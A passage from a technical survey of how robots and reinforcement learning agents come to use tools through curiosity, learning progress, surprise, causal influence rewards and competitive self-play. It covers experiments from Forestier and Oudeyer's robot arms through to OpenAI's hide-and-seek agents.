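Forestier and colleagues compared this with a robot that set goals only for the ball. It explored each object no more than a robot making random movements did. To reach a goal, the robot looks for the past movement whose outcome came closest, but until the ball has moved, every past movement has the same outcome for the ball, so the robot has no basis for choosing one. It ends up making small variations on movements that don't reach a joystick. Because it never sets goals for the joysticks, it misses the hundreds of things it could have learned about them.

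Oudeyer gives the example of a baby who has seen a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. If the baby only tried to reduce its distance to the sweets, it would crawl to the foot of the cupboard and stretch out an arm. It would do better to forget the sweets for a few months and play until it could walk and push chairs around.

In a 2017 experiment, a hand-written sequence was also unreliable. It gave each of the seven useful objects one seventh of the run, or about 714 attempts, starting with the hand and ending with the sound. In some runs the robot didn't find the next object in time, and the rest of the run was largely wasted. Only the robots that chose their own objects discovered the light and the sound.

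But the robot that chose by learning progress did about as well as the one that chose at random. Each method was run only three times, too few to detect any but a large difference, and Forestier and colleagues said they needed more runs. The 2017 evidence therefore supports letting a robot practise with many objects. It doesn't support explaining the robot's success by Oudeyer's 2018 account, in which learning progress leads the robot from the hand to the joysticks, the crane and the ball.

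### The cat, the dog and the noisy television

The random movers are in the scene to test for agents that seek the wrong kind of novelty. Suppose an agent rewarded itself for wrongly predicting what an object will do. It would get no reward from a black square, which is easy to predict, and a large reward from the hand that shrank as it learned. The reward from the cat would never shrink, because a random walk stays unpredictable however much the agent practices. The cat would eventually be the most rewarding thing in the scene, and the agent would ignore the sticks. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching a screen full of static.

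A constant error should produce no learning progress, but the 2016 formula doesn't quite achieve this. It takes the absolute value of the difference, so chance improvements and chance deteriorations both count as progress instead of cancelling out. The cat attracted little interest because it didn't move much, and a cat that moved more would have attracted more. In 2017, Forestier and colleagues dropped the absolute value, so that random gains and losses average out to about zero.

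Neither experiment included an agent rewarded for raw prediction error, so neither shows such an agent getting stuck on the cat. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test of one in a simulated world where some places show random values. The agent's error stopped falling after about 14,000 steps, at 5.5 to 5.9. An agent rewarded for how much each training step reduced its error got down to 2.9, but this was still worse on average than exploring at random. Training on a random value improves the prediction of that value, and the agent counts this as progress even though the next value will be just as hard to predict. So learning progress protects an agent from noise only if the agent measures it over enough attempts.

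The cat and the dog are also a mild form of the problem, because they move regardless of what the arm does. *CIG* (2026) uses a harder form, in which a certain action changes the agent's view unpredictably, so the agent can keep producing novelty by repeating that action. Tool use has this kind of noise too. For example, a ball may move only when the agent hits it with a stick, but bounce off in a different direction each time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls reliable exploration amid such noise an open problem and proposes another version of learning progress as a remedy, inspired by evidence that people keep track of their own progress when they explore.

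### The longer experiments of 2022

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) published a much longer journal version under the same title, with new experiments. The real robot made 20,000 attempts per run, which would take about 40 hours at the 2017 pace, and the number of runs per method rose from three to between 6 and 23. For each object, the table shows the median percentage of possible positions (or brightness or pitch levels) that the robot had produced by the end of a run.

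| Object | Random movements | Ball goals only | Random choice of object | Choice by learning progress | Hand-written sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Crane | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

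This time, learning progress beat random choice by a statistically significant margin for both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound. It roughly doubled the median for the light and the sound, but the difference for the ball was tiny. The hand-written sequence did about as well as learning progress, but its designers had to know the right order in advance.

The path from object to object also differed slightly. Attempts at goals for the hand moved the left joystick only 0.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% for random movements, so the first step came mostly from random movement and little from practice with the hand. The later steps resembled those of 2017. Attempts at goals for the left joystick moved the right one 3.3% of the time, and attempts at goals for the right joystick moved the crane 23% of the time.

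Forestier and colleagues also ran a revised version of the flat simulation without the cat, the dog and the eight things that never moved. Choosing objects at random then worked about as well as choosing them by learning progress. When they put the ten distractors back, random choice did worse, while the performance of learning progress hardly changed. Learning progress mainly saves an agent from wasting time on things it can't affect, so its value depends on how many of these there are, and a kitchen or a workshop contains many more than ten.

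The journal version also changed how the agent varies an old movement. The earlier programs altered the whole movement a little, so an attempt based on a successful grasp often missed the stick. The new program exactly repeats everything up to the moment the target object began to move and varies only what comes after. In the simulation, this raised the success rate from 7% to 95% for attempts to move the magnetic stick, and from 0.9% to 53% for attempts to move the toy. The agents explored a median of 62% of the stick's possible positions with this method and 13% without it. When they kept the method but chose objects at random instead of by learning progress, they explored 37%, so the new way of varying movements made more difference than learning progress did. The method is also a fairly strong hint from the designers, because it suits tasks in which one thing must be grasped before another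 can move, and it works best when everything starts in the same place each time.

Even with all this help, most agents struggled with the last link. After 100,000 attempts, the median agent had explored only 3% of the magnetic toy's positions. The best agents had explored about 60%, while at least a quarter of all agents had explored practically none.

A third setting, in the video game Minecraft, required a longer chain of steps. The agent had to find a pickaxe, break blocks with it and then push a cart that stood behind them. Agents acting at random found the pickaxe in 0.04% of attempts and never moved the cart in 800,000 attempts. When agents set goals for their own position, they found the pickaxe about 10% of the time. Goals for the pickaxe led them to break blocks about 1% of the time, and goals for the blocks led them to the cart about 8% of the time. After 40,000 attempts, agents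 that used learning progress to choose which object to set goals for had pushed the cart to many different places. But when Forestier and colleagues asked them to bring it to a particular place, the median agent succeeded in 11% of cases. The figure was 9% for agents that chose objects at random, which is not a significant difference, and agents that had set goals only for the cart always failed.

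### What the agents received and what they learned

Nobody rewarded these agents for using a tool, showed them how to use one or programmed a grasp for them. They had less built in than Stoytchev's robot, which came with a ready-made grasp. The program treated the stick, the hand and the cat alike, and the agents came to practise more with the sticks because they were improving at using them.

They did, however, receive the division of the world into objects. On the real robot, sensors read the positions of the joysticks and the crane, a camera tracked the ball, and a model of the arm supplied the position of the hand. The program therefore started with a list of 15 separate objects, the numbers that described each one, and the assumption that each was worth setting goals for. In simulation, agents that got the same 93 numbers in one undivided list reached 14 cells instead of 415. Forestier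 and Oudeyer defend this choice by arguing that people probably know a good deal about objects by the time they learn to use tools. That is a reasonable assumption for a model of children, but an agent that starts with camera pixels would first have to find the objects.

Whether the real robot used a tool is also debatable. Its joystick is fixed to a base, like the lever that Beck's definition excludes, and controls the crane electronically, so the researchers could have connected it to anything. The joystick does count as a tool under the simpler standard of moving one object so that it changes another, and so does the crane when it hits the ball. The sticks in the simulation are clearer examples of tools.

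The agents learned less about tools than their behaviour suggests. For each object, the lookup version stores whole arm movements and their results. To move the toy, it repeats a movement that moved the toy before, including the grasp of the stick. It does not record that the stick moved the toy. If the stick were somewhere else, the old movement would close the gripper on empty space. Forestier and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would do worse if the starting arrangement varied a lot, and suggest training a single neural network on all the goals to generalise better.

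### Learning what to aim for

Designers can supply less by having the agent learn its goal spaces too. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018), the agent first observes the effects that another agent produces, builds a compact description of them, and uses it as a space to pick goals from. A follow-up applied this to scenes with several objects, with a separate goal space for each. Designers no longer need to list the objects, but the agent needs to have seen interesting things happen before it starts. If somebody has to move the ball in front of it, the observations already contain part of what the agent was meant to discover.

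In *Exploration with Intrinsic Motivation using Object-Action-Outcome Latent Space*, Sener, Nagai and colleagues (2020) let a simulated robot arm sort its own practice into categories. The arm first made a short series of random attempts at grasping or pushing a cup, a cylinder or a ball. A neural network compressed the object's appearance, the action and the result of each attempt into three numbers, and a clustering program sorted the attempts into five groups. The arm then practised mainly in whichever group its predictions were improving fastest. It learned faster than versions that grouped attempts by object, action or result alone. It also learned to predict the results of grasping before those of pushing, which partly resembles the order in infants. The five groups corresponded to recognisable kinds of manipulation, although nobody had labelled them. But the arm handled one object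 at a time, so it could not have discovered a tool, and the designers still supplied measurements of how far the object had moved and turned.

### Children who keep several methods in use

Children learning to use tools rarely go straight from a bad method to a good one. The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that they keep several methods in use at once, and that they use each one more often and then less often, like overlapping waves. In *Overlapping Waves in Tool Use Development* (2016), Forestier and Oudeyer asked whether learning progress could produce this pattern.

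They started from an experiment by Zhe Chen and Siegler, in which children of one and a half and two and a half years tried to get a toy that was out of reach. Only one of the six tools on the table was suitable. When the mother only asked for the toy, fewer than 10% of the younger children and fewer than 20% of the older ones got it with the tool, even by the third problem. After using a tool for the first time, the younger children still used other methods, such as leaning forward to grab the toy, in 84% of the remaining trials, and the older ones in 48%. If an adult had pointed out the right tool or demonstrated its use, the younger children used other methods in about 20% of the remaining trials and the older ones in about 4%.

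Chen and Siegler saw clear overlapping waves in the average frequencies of the methods. Forestier and Oudeyer object that an average can look smooth even if each child switches abruptly, as long as they switch at different times. They think only the children without help kept mixing methods.

The model is another flat arm, with one magnetic stick and one block that it can pick up by hand or with the stick. The agent first plays for 1,000 to 10,000 attempts, with the block always starting within the hand's reach. It then gets 200 attempts at each of three problems in which the block is out of the hand's reach. Forestier and Oudeyer compare four rules for choosing between hand and stick. The agent scores each method either by how well it has worked nearby or by how much progress it is making, then either nearly always picks the higher-scoring one or divides its attempts in proportion to the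 two scores.

With the rule that divided attempts in proportion to progress, 25 of the 100 agents solved the first problem after 1,000 attempts at play, and 50 did after 10,000. Under all four rules, the success rate rose from each problem to the next. Agents that nearly always chose the method that had worked best had success rates 5 to 20 percentage points lower than the others. Choosing in proportion to progress worked slightly better than choosing in proportion to past success. Only these two rules produced agents that kept using both hand and stick and changed their preference gradually, as the unaided children did.

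This partly answers the question of what such agents do when the arrangement changes, since the block was in a new place each time. But these agents were given more knowledge than the 2016 arm. Forestier and Oudeyer gave them separate models relating hand to stick, hand to block and stick to block, and a ready-made choice between a hand method and a stick method, so the stick was a possible tool from the beginning. The model also doesn't explain why the methods overlap, because a rule that divides attempts in proportion to two scores will mix the methods whatever the scores measure. And a child in the laboratory has only a handful of trials per problem, while the agent had 200.

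Forestier and Oudeyer suggest that a child in this situation may be less interested in getting the toy than in finding out which method gets it. Their results fit this explanation, but they fit Siegler's explanation that children favour what has worked equally well. The two explanations make different predictions about a method that works every time and has stopped improving. A child who favours success should keep using it, while a child who seeks progress should get bored and try something else.

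## An agent that learns from surprising contacts

The simulated arms of Forestier and colleagues moved a toy by repeating stored movements, which work only if the stick is always in the same place. To use a stick from any starting position, an agent has to know to move its hand to the stick first. The agent in *Control What You Can* (Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues, 2019) learns such relations from moments when its predictions about an object suddenly fail, since a sudden failure often means that something has just touched the object.

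### An arena with four objects

The agent is a ball in a walled square arena, 20 units wide, and moves by applying a force to itself in two directions. The arena also contains four objects. One is a tool that is easy to pick up. The second is a heavy object that moves only with the help of the tool. The third responds to the agent in half of the attempts and stays stuck in the rest. The fourth wanders at random and never responds to the agent. An attempt lasts at most 1,600 time steps.

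The agent observes its own position and speed, the position of every object, and which objects it is holding. Blaes and colleagues sorted the positions into five groups, one for the agent and one for each object, and had the agent treat each group as something to control. They did not tell it which group was the tool or that one object could move another.

Each group has its own policy, which earns more reward the closer the object is to its goal. For the heavy object, this reward is useless at first because the agent can't change the object's distance from the goal without the tool.

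### A bump and a failed prediction

The program also trains a neural network to predict how the agent's observations will change in the next time step. While the agent practises driving to random places, the tool lies still, so the network learns to predict that it won't move. Eventually the agent runs into the tool by accident. The tool starts to move with the agent, and the network's prediction of the tool's position is wrong.

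The program marks this moment as surprising for the tool if the prediction error has jumped by much more than usual:

| e(t) − e(t−1) | > μ + 5σ

Here e(t) is the squared error in predicting the tool's position at time t. The average of all the step-to-step changes in this error so far is μ, and their standard deviation, which measures how much they usually vary, is σ. Blaes and colleagues assumed that the changes follow a normal distribution. If they did, with an average near zero, chance alone would produce a surprise about once in 1.7 million steps.

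Each object has its own μ and σ, which guards against the noisy-TV problem. The network can never predict the randomly moving object's path well, so the errors vary a lot, σ is large, and the object's ordinary lurches do not count as surprising.

### Learning which positions must match

The surprising moments become training examples for a small network that Blaes and colleagues call a goal proposal network. There is one for each pair of tasks, such as moving oneself and then moving the tool. It gives every situation a score between 0 and 1 for how good a moment it is to switch from the first task to the second:

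G(s) = exp( −γ · Σ (a·s_k + b·s_l + c)² )

The situation s is the list of all the numbers the agent observes. The sum runs over every pair of these numbers, s_k and s_l, and each pair has its own learned weights a, b and c. The function exp(−x) is 1 when x is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as x grows, so the score is 1 only if every bracket is 0. The learned number γ determines how quickly the score falls.

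Suppose s_k is the agent's x-coordinate and s_l is the tool's. With a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, the bracket is the difference between them. If the y-coordinates have the same weights and all other weights are 0, the score depends only on the distance between agent and tool. With γ = 1, the score is 1 at the tool, 0.37 one unit away and 0.02 two units away. Changing c to 2 for the x-coordinates would make the score highest when the agent is two units to the left of the tool, which might be useful for grasping it by its handle.

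In training, the target score is 1 for moments when the second object behaved unexpectedly or a switch led to success, and 0 for all others. While the agent is dragging the tool along, nothing surprising happens any more, although agent and tool are still in the same place. A target of 0 for these moments would wrongly teach the network to give that situation a low score, so the program discards moments with a target of 0 that follow one with a target of 1. It also balances the few positive examples against the many others in each batch of training data.

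The network learned the relation from about ten surprising contacts. Blaes and colleagues suggest that it may need so few because its formula can express only relations between positions. This restriction also builds substantial knowledge into the network.

To use what it has learned, the program holds the tool's coordinates fixed and calculates which agent position gives the highest score. That position becomes the agent's next goal, and the program recalculates it every five steps. This works wherever the tool is. For the step from the tool to the heavy object, the network learned that the agent, tool and heavy object must all be in the same place.

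### Which skill comes first

The agent also has to find out that it should go to the tool before trying to move it. For each task i and each task j that might precede it, the program keeps a running average of

1 − T/1600 + 0.001 × surprise

where T is the number of steps that task i took after task j, or 1,600 if it failed. The surprise term is 1 if object i sprang a surprise during the attempt and 0 otherwise. If the agent first drives to the tool and then needs 400 steps to bring it to its goal, the value is 0.75. If it skips the first step and fails, the value is 0. The program divides each average by the total for task i and uses the results as probabilities for choosing the preceding task.

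The factor of 0.001 matters early on because, until task i has succeeded at least once, every average consists only of surprises. If surprises with the tool have occurred only after the agent set out to move itself, this order gets a probability of 1, however small its average is. In about 5% of cases the program picks a preceding task at random, so it can still correct a bad start.

The probabilities form a graph of which task should come before which. To plan how to move the heavy object, the program works backwards through the graph. Moving the object requires the tool, and getting the tool requires the agent to move itself, which it can do without any earlier step. The agent then carries out the steps in forward order.

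A bandit algorithm decides which object to practise with. As in the experiments of Forestier and colleagues, it favours objects with which the agent is making learning progress, measured here by how much the success rate over the last ten attempts changes with each new attempt. A surprise adds a bonus of 0.1. The program uses the absolute value of the change so that it also detects when a skill gets worse, but this makes the agent appear to keep making progress with the object that responds half the time. Each new result replaces the one from ten attempts earlier, and for an otherwise perfect agent the two differ half the time, which moves the success rate by 0.1. The apparent progress therefore averages 0.05 forever. Once the agent had learned everything it could, it spent most of its time on this object.

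### What the agent learned to control

Blaes and colleagues measured the average success rate over the five groups. The highest possible average is 70%, because the agent can learn to control itself, the tool and the heavy object completely, another object half the time and the last one never. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds, and after about 10 million steps, or at least 6,250 attempts, the agent controlled everything that could be controlled.

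The agent first learned to move itself, then the tool and the object that responds half the time. It could control the heavy object after about 3.5 million steps, or roughly 2,200 full-length attempts. Nobody rewarded it for picking up the tool on the way to the heavy object or showed it the order in which to do things.

Four other methods learned only to move the agent itself. One was soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another divided a task between a higher and a lower policy. The remaining two added a curiosity bonus to soft actor-critic, one rewarding prediction errors and the other rewarding the same surprise signal that Blaes and colleagues used. So the surprise signal did not help when it served only as a reward. The successful agent used the signal mainly to pick out the examples from which it learned where it had to be.

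The first two methods also got an extra reward for being close to the tool. They then learned to move the tool, though more slowly than the agent without this reward, and they never learned to move the heavy object.

Blaes and colleagues also tested their agent with parts removed. When it chose tasks at random instead of by learning progress, it learned the difficult tasks more slowly. Without the surprise signal, it did no better than soft actor-critic. Its goal proposal networks could then get positive examples only when the agent successfully switched from one task to the next. This hardly ever happened, because the networks had almost no positive examples to learn from and proposed random places.

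### A hook, a box and goal relabelling

The second experiment was closer to the stick and the ball, with a simulated robot arm at a table with a hook and a box. The gripper could not reach the box, so the robot had to pull it in with the hook. The three tasks were to move the gripper, the hook and the box to given positions. Blaes and colleagues lowered the surprise threshold to 3σ, which a normally distributed signal crosses by chance about once in 370 steps.

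The agent learned all three tasks almost perfectly. So did DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous movements, when combined with goal relabelling. This combination had no surprise signal, task graph or goal proposal networks, but it took longer to learn to use the hook and move the box. The other methods were slow to learn to reach and never learned the other two tasks.

Goal relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 as "hindsight experience replay", is a way to learn from failures. Suppose the robot is meant to bring the box to point A, but the hook slips and the box ends up at point B. With a sparse reward, the agent would learn nothing from this. The program therefore stores the attempt a second time with B as the goal. This version counts as a success, so the policy learns how to bring a box to B. Because the policy receives the goal as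 part of its input, it can combine what it learns about many accidental goals and eventually reach the goals it is given. Blaes and colleagues used about four relabelled examples for every original one.

Relabelling cannot help if the box never moves, because every attempt then has the same outcome, as happened with the robot that set goals only for the ball. The method therefore depends on chance contacts. Blaes and colleagues note that these were frequent at the table, where the hook and box were relatively close together, but unlikely in the arena.

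The table setup made the task easier in other ways too. The box always started beside the far end of the hook, on the side nearer the robot, and its goal was always closer to the robot. A robot that pulled the hook towards itself would often have dragged the box along, as the infants did with a toy inside the head of the rake. If some goals had required pushing the box away, the hook would have needed to touch it on different sides for different goals, and a goal proposal network with a single fixed offset could not represent that.

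The two experiments do not cleanly compare surprise with relabelling. At the table, Blaes and colleagues used relabelling for their agent's own policies, so the result shows that their additions sped up learning, but not that the additions were necessary. In the arena, they did not test relabelling. It would probably have failed, because the agent rarely met an object by accident.

### Measuring influence directly

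A surprise is only an indirect sign that the agent has affected something. It can also occur when an object moves by itself, and it disappears once the agent can predict the contact. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimated whether the agent's actions could make a difference to an object at a given moment. They called the measure causal action influence:

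C(s) = average over actions a of D( P(s′ | s, a) ‖ P(s′ | s) )

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the object's state one time step later. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each possible next state if the agent takes action a, and P(s′ | s) is the same probability averaged over all actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The influence is therefore 0 if the object's next state doesn't depend on the agent's action.

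Suppose an arm can push a puck in four directions and chooses one at random.

| Puck | Influence |
|---|---|
| Always goes where the arm pushes it | 2 bits |
| Goes where the arm pushes it half the time, otherwise stays put | 1 bit |
| Jumps in a random direction whatever the arm does | 0 bits |
| Lies out of the arm's reach | 0 bits |

In the first row, four outcomes are equally likely and knowing the action removes all the uncertainty, for a score of 2 bits. In the second, the uncertainty is also 2 bits, but knowing the action removes only 1. The randomly jumping puck is as unpredictable as the one in the first row, but it scores 0, so an agent that seeks influence has no reason to watch it.

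The agent doesn't know the probabilities, so Seitzer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the object's next position and how uncertain that prediction was, then compared its predictions for 64 random actions. The measure describes a situation, not a single action. If an arm next to a cup moves away, the agent still has influence over the cup at that moment, because another action would have knocked it.

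Seitzer and colleagues checked the estimates against an approximate calculation of what a simulated robot arm could reach in one step during a task in which it had to pick up an object. Given one situation with influence and one without, the estimate ranked them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulator's record of whether the arm and object were touching ranked them correctly 79% of the time, presumably because an arm can have influence just before it makes contact.

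Seitzer and colleagues then rewarded an agent only for influencing the object. After 2,000 attempts, it had learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added the influence reward to the ordinary reward for putting the object in the right place, the agent reached a 60% success rate four times faster than DDPG with goal relabelling alone. The success rate reached 95% within 3,000 attempts when they also used the influence measure to choose exploratory actions with large expected effects and to replay high-influence attempts more often. They repeated their learning experiments with ten random seeds. The designers again supplied the list of objects, and they also had to specify which object mattered.

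### A legged robot that pushes boxes

Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAIMAN*, applied the influence reward to a four-legged robot that had to push a box to a target with its body. They first trained a walking policy. A second policy set the robot's target speed and turning rate five times a second. This policy received one reward when the box reached the target, another for influence over the box, and a small penalty for abrupt changes in its commands.

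Learning the effects of pushing entirely from experience was too slow, so the program was given a simple rule. If the robot is close to the box and moving towards it, the box moves away along the line between them, as fast as the robot approaches. A neural network learned only to correct the rule for effects such as friction and collisions with walls.

In simulation, Yuan and colleagues compared the methods over 800 attempts with each of three random seeds. With no walls in the way, a plain reward for staying close to the box worked about as well as the influence reward. When the robot had to steer the box around one or more walls, only the influence reward and a novelty reward called random network distillation had notable success, and the influence reward did better. The researchers had restricted the novelty reward to the box. When they applied it to everything the robot observed, the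 robot wandered around without doing anything useful.

The influence reward also failed in the tasks with walls if the program used only the simple rule or only the neural network, so the result depended on the supplied rule. In a task without walls, where a cart with two ordinary and two swivelling wheels replaced the box, the robot succeeded in about 90% of attempts, similar to the best competing method. The trained policy also worked without further training on a real Unitree Go2 robot, which pushed a 5.5 kg box to a target and around a wall. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of everything involved.

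The robot had to find only one coupling, the one between its body and the box. A tool would add another.

### Influence over an object and influence between objects

Influence rewards belong to a broader family based on empowerment, the idea that an agent should seek situations in which its actions reliably determine what happens. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, use the example of a stick to explain why seeking empowerment might lead to tool use. Someone who discovers that moving a stick reliably moves the objects it touches can later use the stick to pull in an object out of reach. Seitzer and colleagues' measure would not directly reward this discovery, because it covers only what the agent can do to an object in the next time step.

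The difference shows up in four moments with a stick and a ball:

| Moment | Agent influences stick | Agent influences ball | Stick influences ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent waves the stick far from the ball | Yes | No | No |
| The agent pushes the ball with the stick | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent pushes the ball with its bare hand | No | Yes | No |
| The agent has let go of the stick, which rolls into the ball | No | No | Yes |

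In the first row, an agent rewarded for influence over every object can keep earning reward by waving the stick, so it has little reason to look for the ball. In the second and third rows, the agent gets the same kind of influence reward for the ball, so it cannot learn from that reward that the stick mattered. In the last row, the agent gets no reward because its present actions no longer affect the ball, even though it caused the ball's movement a moment earlier. Seitzer and colleagues named influence between objects as the next thing to work on, because an agent needs it to recognise its own indirect effects.

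*ELDEN* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to cook a meatball. A robot that seeks prediction errors keeps rolling the meatball around the pot, because its exact path is hard to predict. A robot that seeks influence holds on to the pot with the meatball inside, because it would lose control of both if it put the pot on the stove, even though the stove could then heat the meatball.

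The solution is to reward the agent for uncertainty about whether one thing affects another, not about how. The program trains several neural networks to predict what will happen next. For each pair of things, it checks how much a network's prediction for the second would change if the first were in a slightly different state. If the change exceeds a threshold, the first thing affects the second according to that network. The agent's reward is the disagreement between the networks, measured as variance and averaged over all pairs. If three of five networks predict that the stove affects the meatball and two do not, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Once all five agree, the variance is 0, and the agent moves on even if it still can't predict how the meatball will roll.

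Hu and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments. Only their method completed the three tasks with long chains of effects: washing a car, making things in a simplified Minecraft and cooking. The methods that failed included the influence reward of Seitzer and colleagues. In the fourth task, thawing food, an agent with a plain reward for prediction errors learned faster.

Each method had only three runs, and in the harder tasks one of those runs typically found no good policy. A badly chosen threshold could make learning fail completely. The agents also had ready-made actions such as "go to" and "pick up" for each object, so they never had to discover how to grasp anything.

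This approach may also make an agent lose interest in the stick and the ball once it is sure that one can move the other, long before it can put the ball where it wants. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail at tasks that need precise handling, and suggest combining it with curiosity about exact outcomes. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that several of the rewards agents compute for themselves have characteristic weaknesses that the others may offset.

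### Practising interactions as skills

An agent that has noticed an interaction still has to learn to produce it on demand. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses interactions as goals. It describes each moment by a table of which things are affecting which. One policy chooses a table the agent has already seen, and a second policy acts to produce it. The first policy receives a reward of 1/√n when the agent produces a table it has seen n times, so the reward is 0.5 for a table seen 4 times and 0.1 for one seen 100 times. The second receives a reward only if the result matches the chosen table exactly, with a bonus for producing it in different ways.

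Because exact matches are rare at first, Wang and colleagues use goal relabelling here too. If the agent was supposed to hit a nail with a hammer but only picked up the hammer, the program can store the attempt as a success at picking up the hammer. The agent needs this skill before it can hit the nail.

One test of the method used a grid world where a rag can clean a car after the agent has soaked it in a sink. The agents practised for 10 million steps without any outside reward. Two earlier methods, which reward an agent for reaching many distinguishable states, learned only to handle one object at a time, such as picking up the rag or the soap. The new method also learned to soak the rag in the sink. The rag is clearly a tool, since the agent holds it to change the state of the car. When the agents later received tasks with rewards, the new method did better than the others on most of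 ten tasks, some of which involved a simulated household robot in a kitchen with a knife and a peach. *SUSD*, a 2026 paper, starts from the same problem, that methods of this kind fail to make agents engage with everything they can control.

### Building pairs of objects into the world model

The agents described so far that seek effects between objects get a special reward for doing so. Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, kept an ordinary form of curiosity and changed the world model. Their method, CEE-US, uses a graph neural network, which applies the same learned function to every pair of objects and combines the results to predict what each object will do. What the network learns when one block hits another therefore carries over to every other pair of blocks. The agent trains several of these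 networks and plans the sequences of actions for which their predictions differ most. It needs no separate reward for contact, because the predictions differ mainly about what happens near objects.

A simulated robot arm given several blocks started to move them regularly after about 11 minutes of simulated free play. It lifted them after about 40 minutes, and after a little over an hour it often threw them, flipped them and moved several at once. Agents that learned an exploration policy from other forms of curiosity rarely touched a block in more than six hours.

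After about six and a half hours, Sancaktar and colleagues gave the robot reward functions for new tasks. It used its world model to plan how to stack, throw and flip blocks without further training.

In a simpler flat world, the agent had to push four objects to one place. After 100 rounds of free play, it got 70% of the objects there, while an agent whose world model lacked the pairwise structure got 8% there. After 250 rounds, both got about 90% there. The structure made learning much faster but was not necessary. It also let the agent handle three or five objects after practising with four, which the other agent could not do because its list of inputs was fixed. However, the agent can discover only what fits within its short planning horizon, and using a tool usually takes several steps before anything happens to the target.

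### Training on the moments around contact

Contact remains difficult even for methods that relabel goals. In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) use air hockey to explain why. The robot's actions affect the puck only during the brief hit, when the puck's motion depends on the paddle's position and movement. A small error in the predicted effect of the hit carries forward because the robot cannot correct the puck's path afterwards.

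Shen and colleagues use contrastive reinforcement learning, which, much like goal relabelling, treats states the agent reached later in an attempt as goals for the earlier part. Most of these states lie well before or after a contact, so the agent learns little about the contact itself. Their method more often picks states in which the distance between the paddle and the puck is close to the distance at which they touch.

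In simulated tasks this improved performance by about 20% on average. On a real air hockey robot, the success rate at hitting the puck into chosen goals rose from 25% to 60%. The designers specified which two things the program should measure the distance between and roughly how far apart they are when they touch, so the program did not have to discover which contact mattered.

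## Hide-and-seek players that learn to use boxes and ramps

The agents in the last two sections practised without opponents, and a formula that rewarded progress, surprise or influence drew them to a stick or a box. An opponent can also draw agents to objects. Whenever one player finds a better way to win, the other has a new problem to solve, without a designer having to specify it. Researchers call the resulting sequence of ever harder problems an autocurriculum.

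Programs that play board games against themselves already worked this way. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind describes how the Go program AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Go players only have stones to place, but researchers at OpenAI gave two competing teams of simulated agents objects they could move. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agents built forts, climbed over walls with ramps and rode on boxes, although they received no direct reward for using these objects.

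### The rules of the game

The game takes place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many robotics researchers use. Each round has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. The program creates a new layout of walls and rooms each time.

An agent moves by applying a force to itself in two directions, and it can also turn. Two other actions work like buttons. "Grab" attaches the nearest object to the agent for as long as the agent keeps the button pressed. Agents have no fingers, so they cannot drop a box by holding it badly. "Lock" fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

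Each agent receives the positions, speeds and sizes of the objects and players that are in front of it and not hidden behind something else, rather than images. Its network treats all boxes alike, whatever order they come in, so anything it learns about one box applies to the others. It also has a memory of the round so far. During training, a second network estimates how the round will turn out, using what the players can't see as well as what they can. All agents share one policy, though Baker and colleagues got the same strategies, with more training, when each agent had its own.

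A round lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and nobody scores. After that, each hider gets +1 for every step when all hiders are out of the seekers' sight, and −1 for every step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A hider whose team stays hidden throughout earns 144 points. The only other reward term is a penalty for leaving the play area.

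The agents learned by self-play, which means that they trained against copies of themselves, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation.

### Six strategies, each an answer to the last

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. Running is a poor way to hide because a seeker only has to see one hider.

After about 25 million rounds, the hiders began to use the preparation phase. They pushed boxes together, or against walls and into doorways, and locked them in place. The seekers could neither see through the boxes nor unlock them, so chasing no longer earned them any reward.

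The seekers needed another 75 million rounds to learn to drag a ramp to the wall of the shelter, run up it and jump in. The delay probably arose because the probabilities of the steps multiply, as in the invented stick example. A hider who happens to leave a box in a doorway may block a line of sight for a few steps and earn a little reward straight away. A seeker earns nothing for dragging a ramp halfway to the shelter, or for putting it in the right place without climbing it.

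In response, the hiders learned after only about 10 million more rounds to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building their shelter. They already knew how to carry and lock things, so only the object and the destination were new. Moving the ramps used up some of their preparation time.

Baker and colleagues thought no new strategies would follow, since the seekers seemed to have no tool left. But after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers had learned to bring an unlocked box to one of the locked ramps. They climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, grabbed it and rode it across the arena to the shelter, which the researchers call box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building, the sixth and last strategy.

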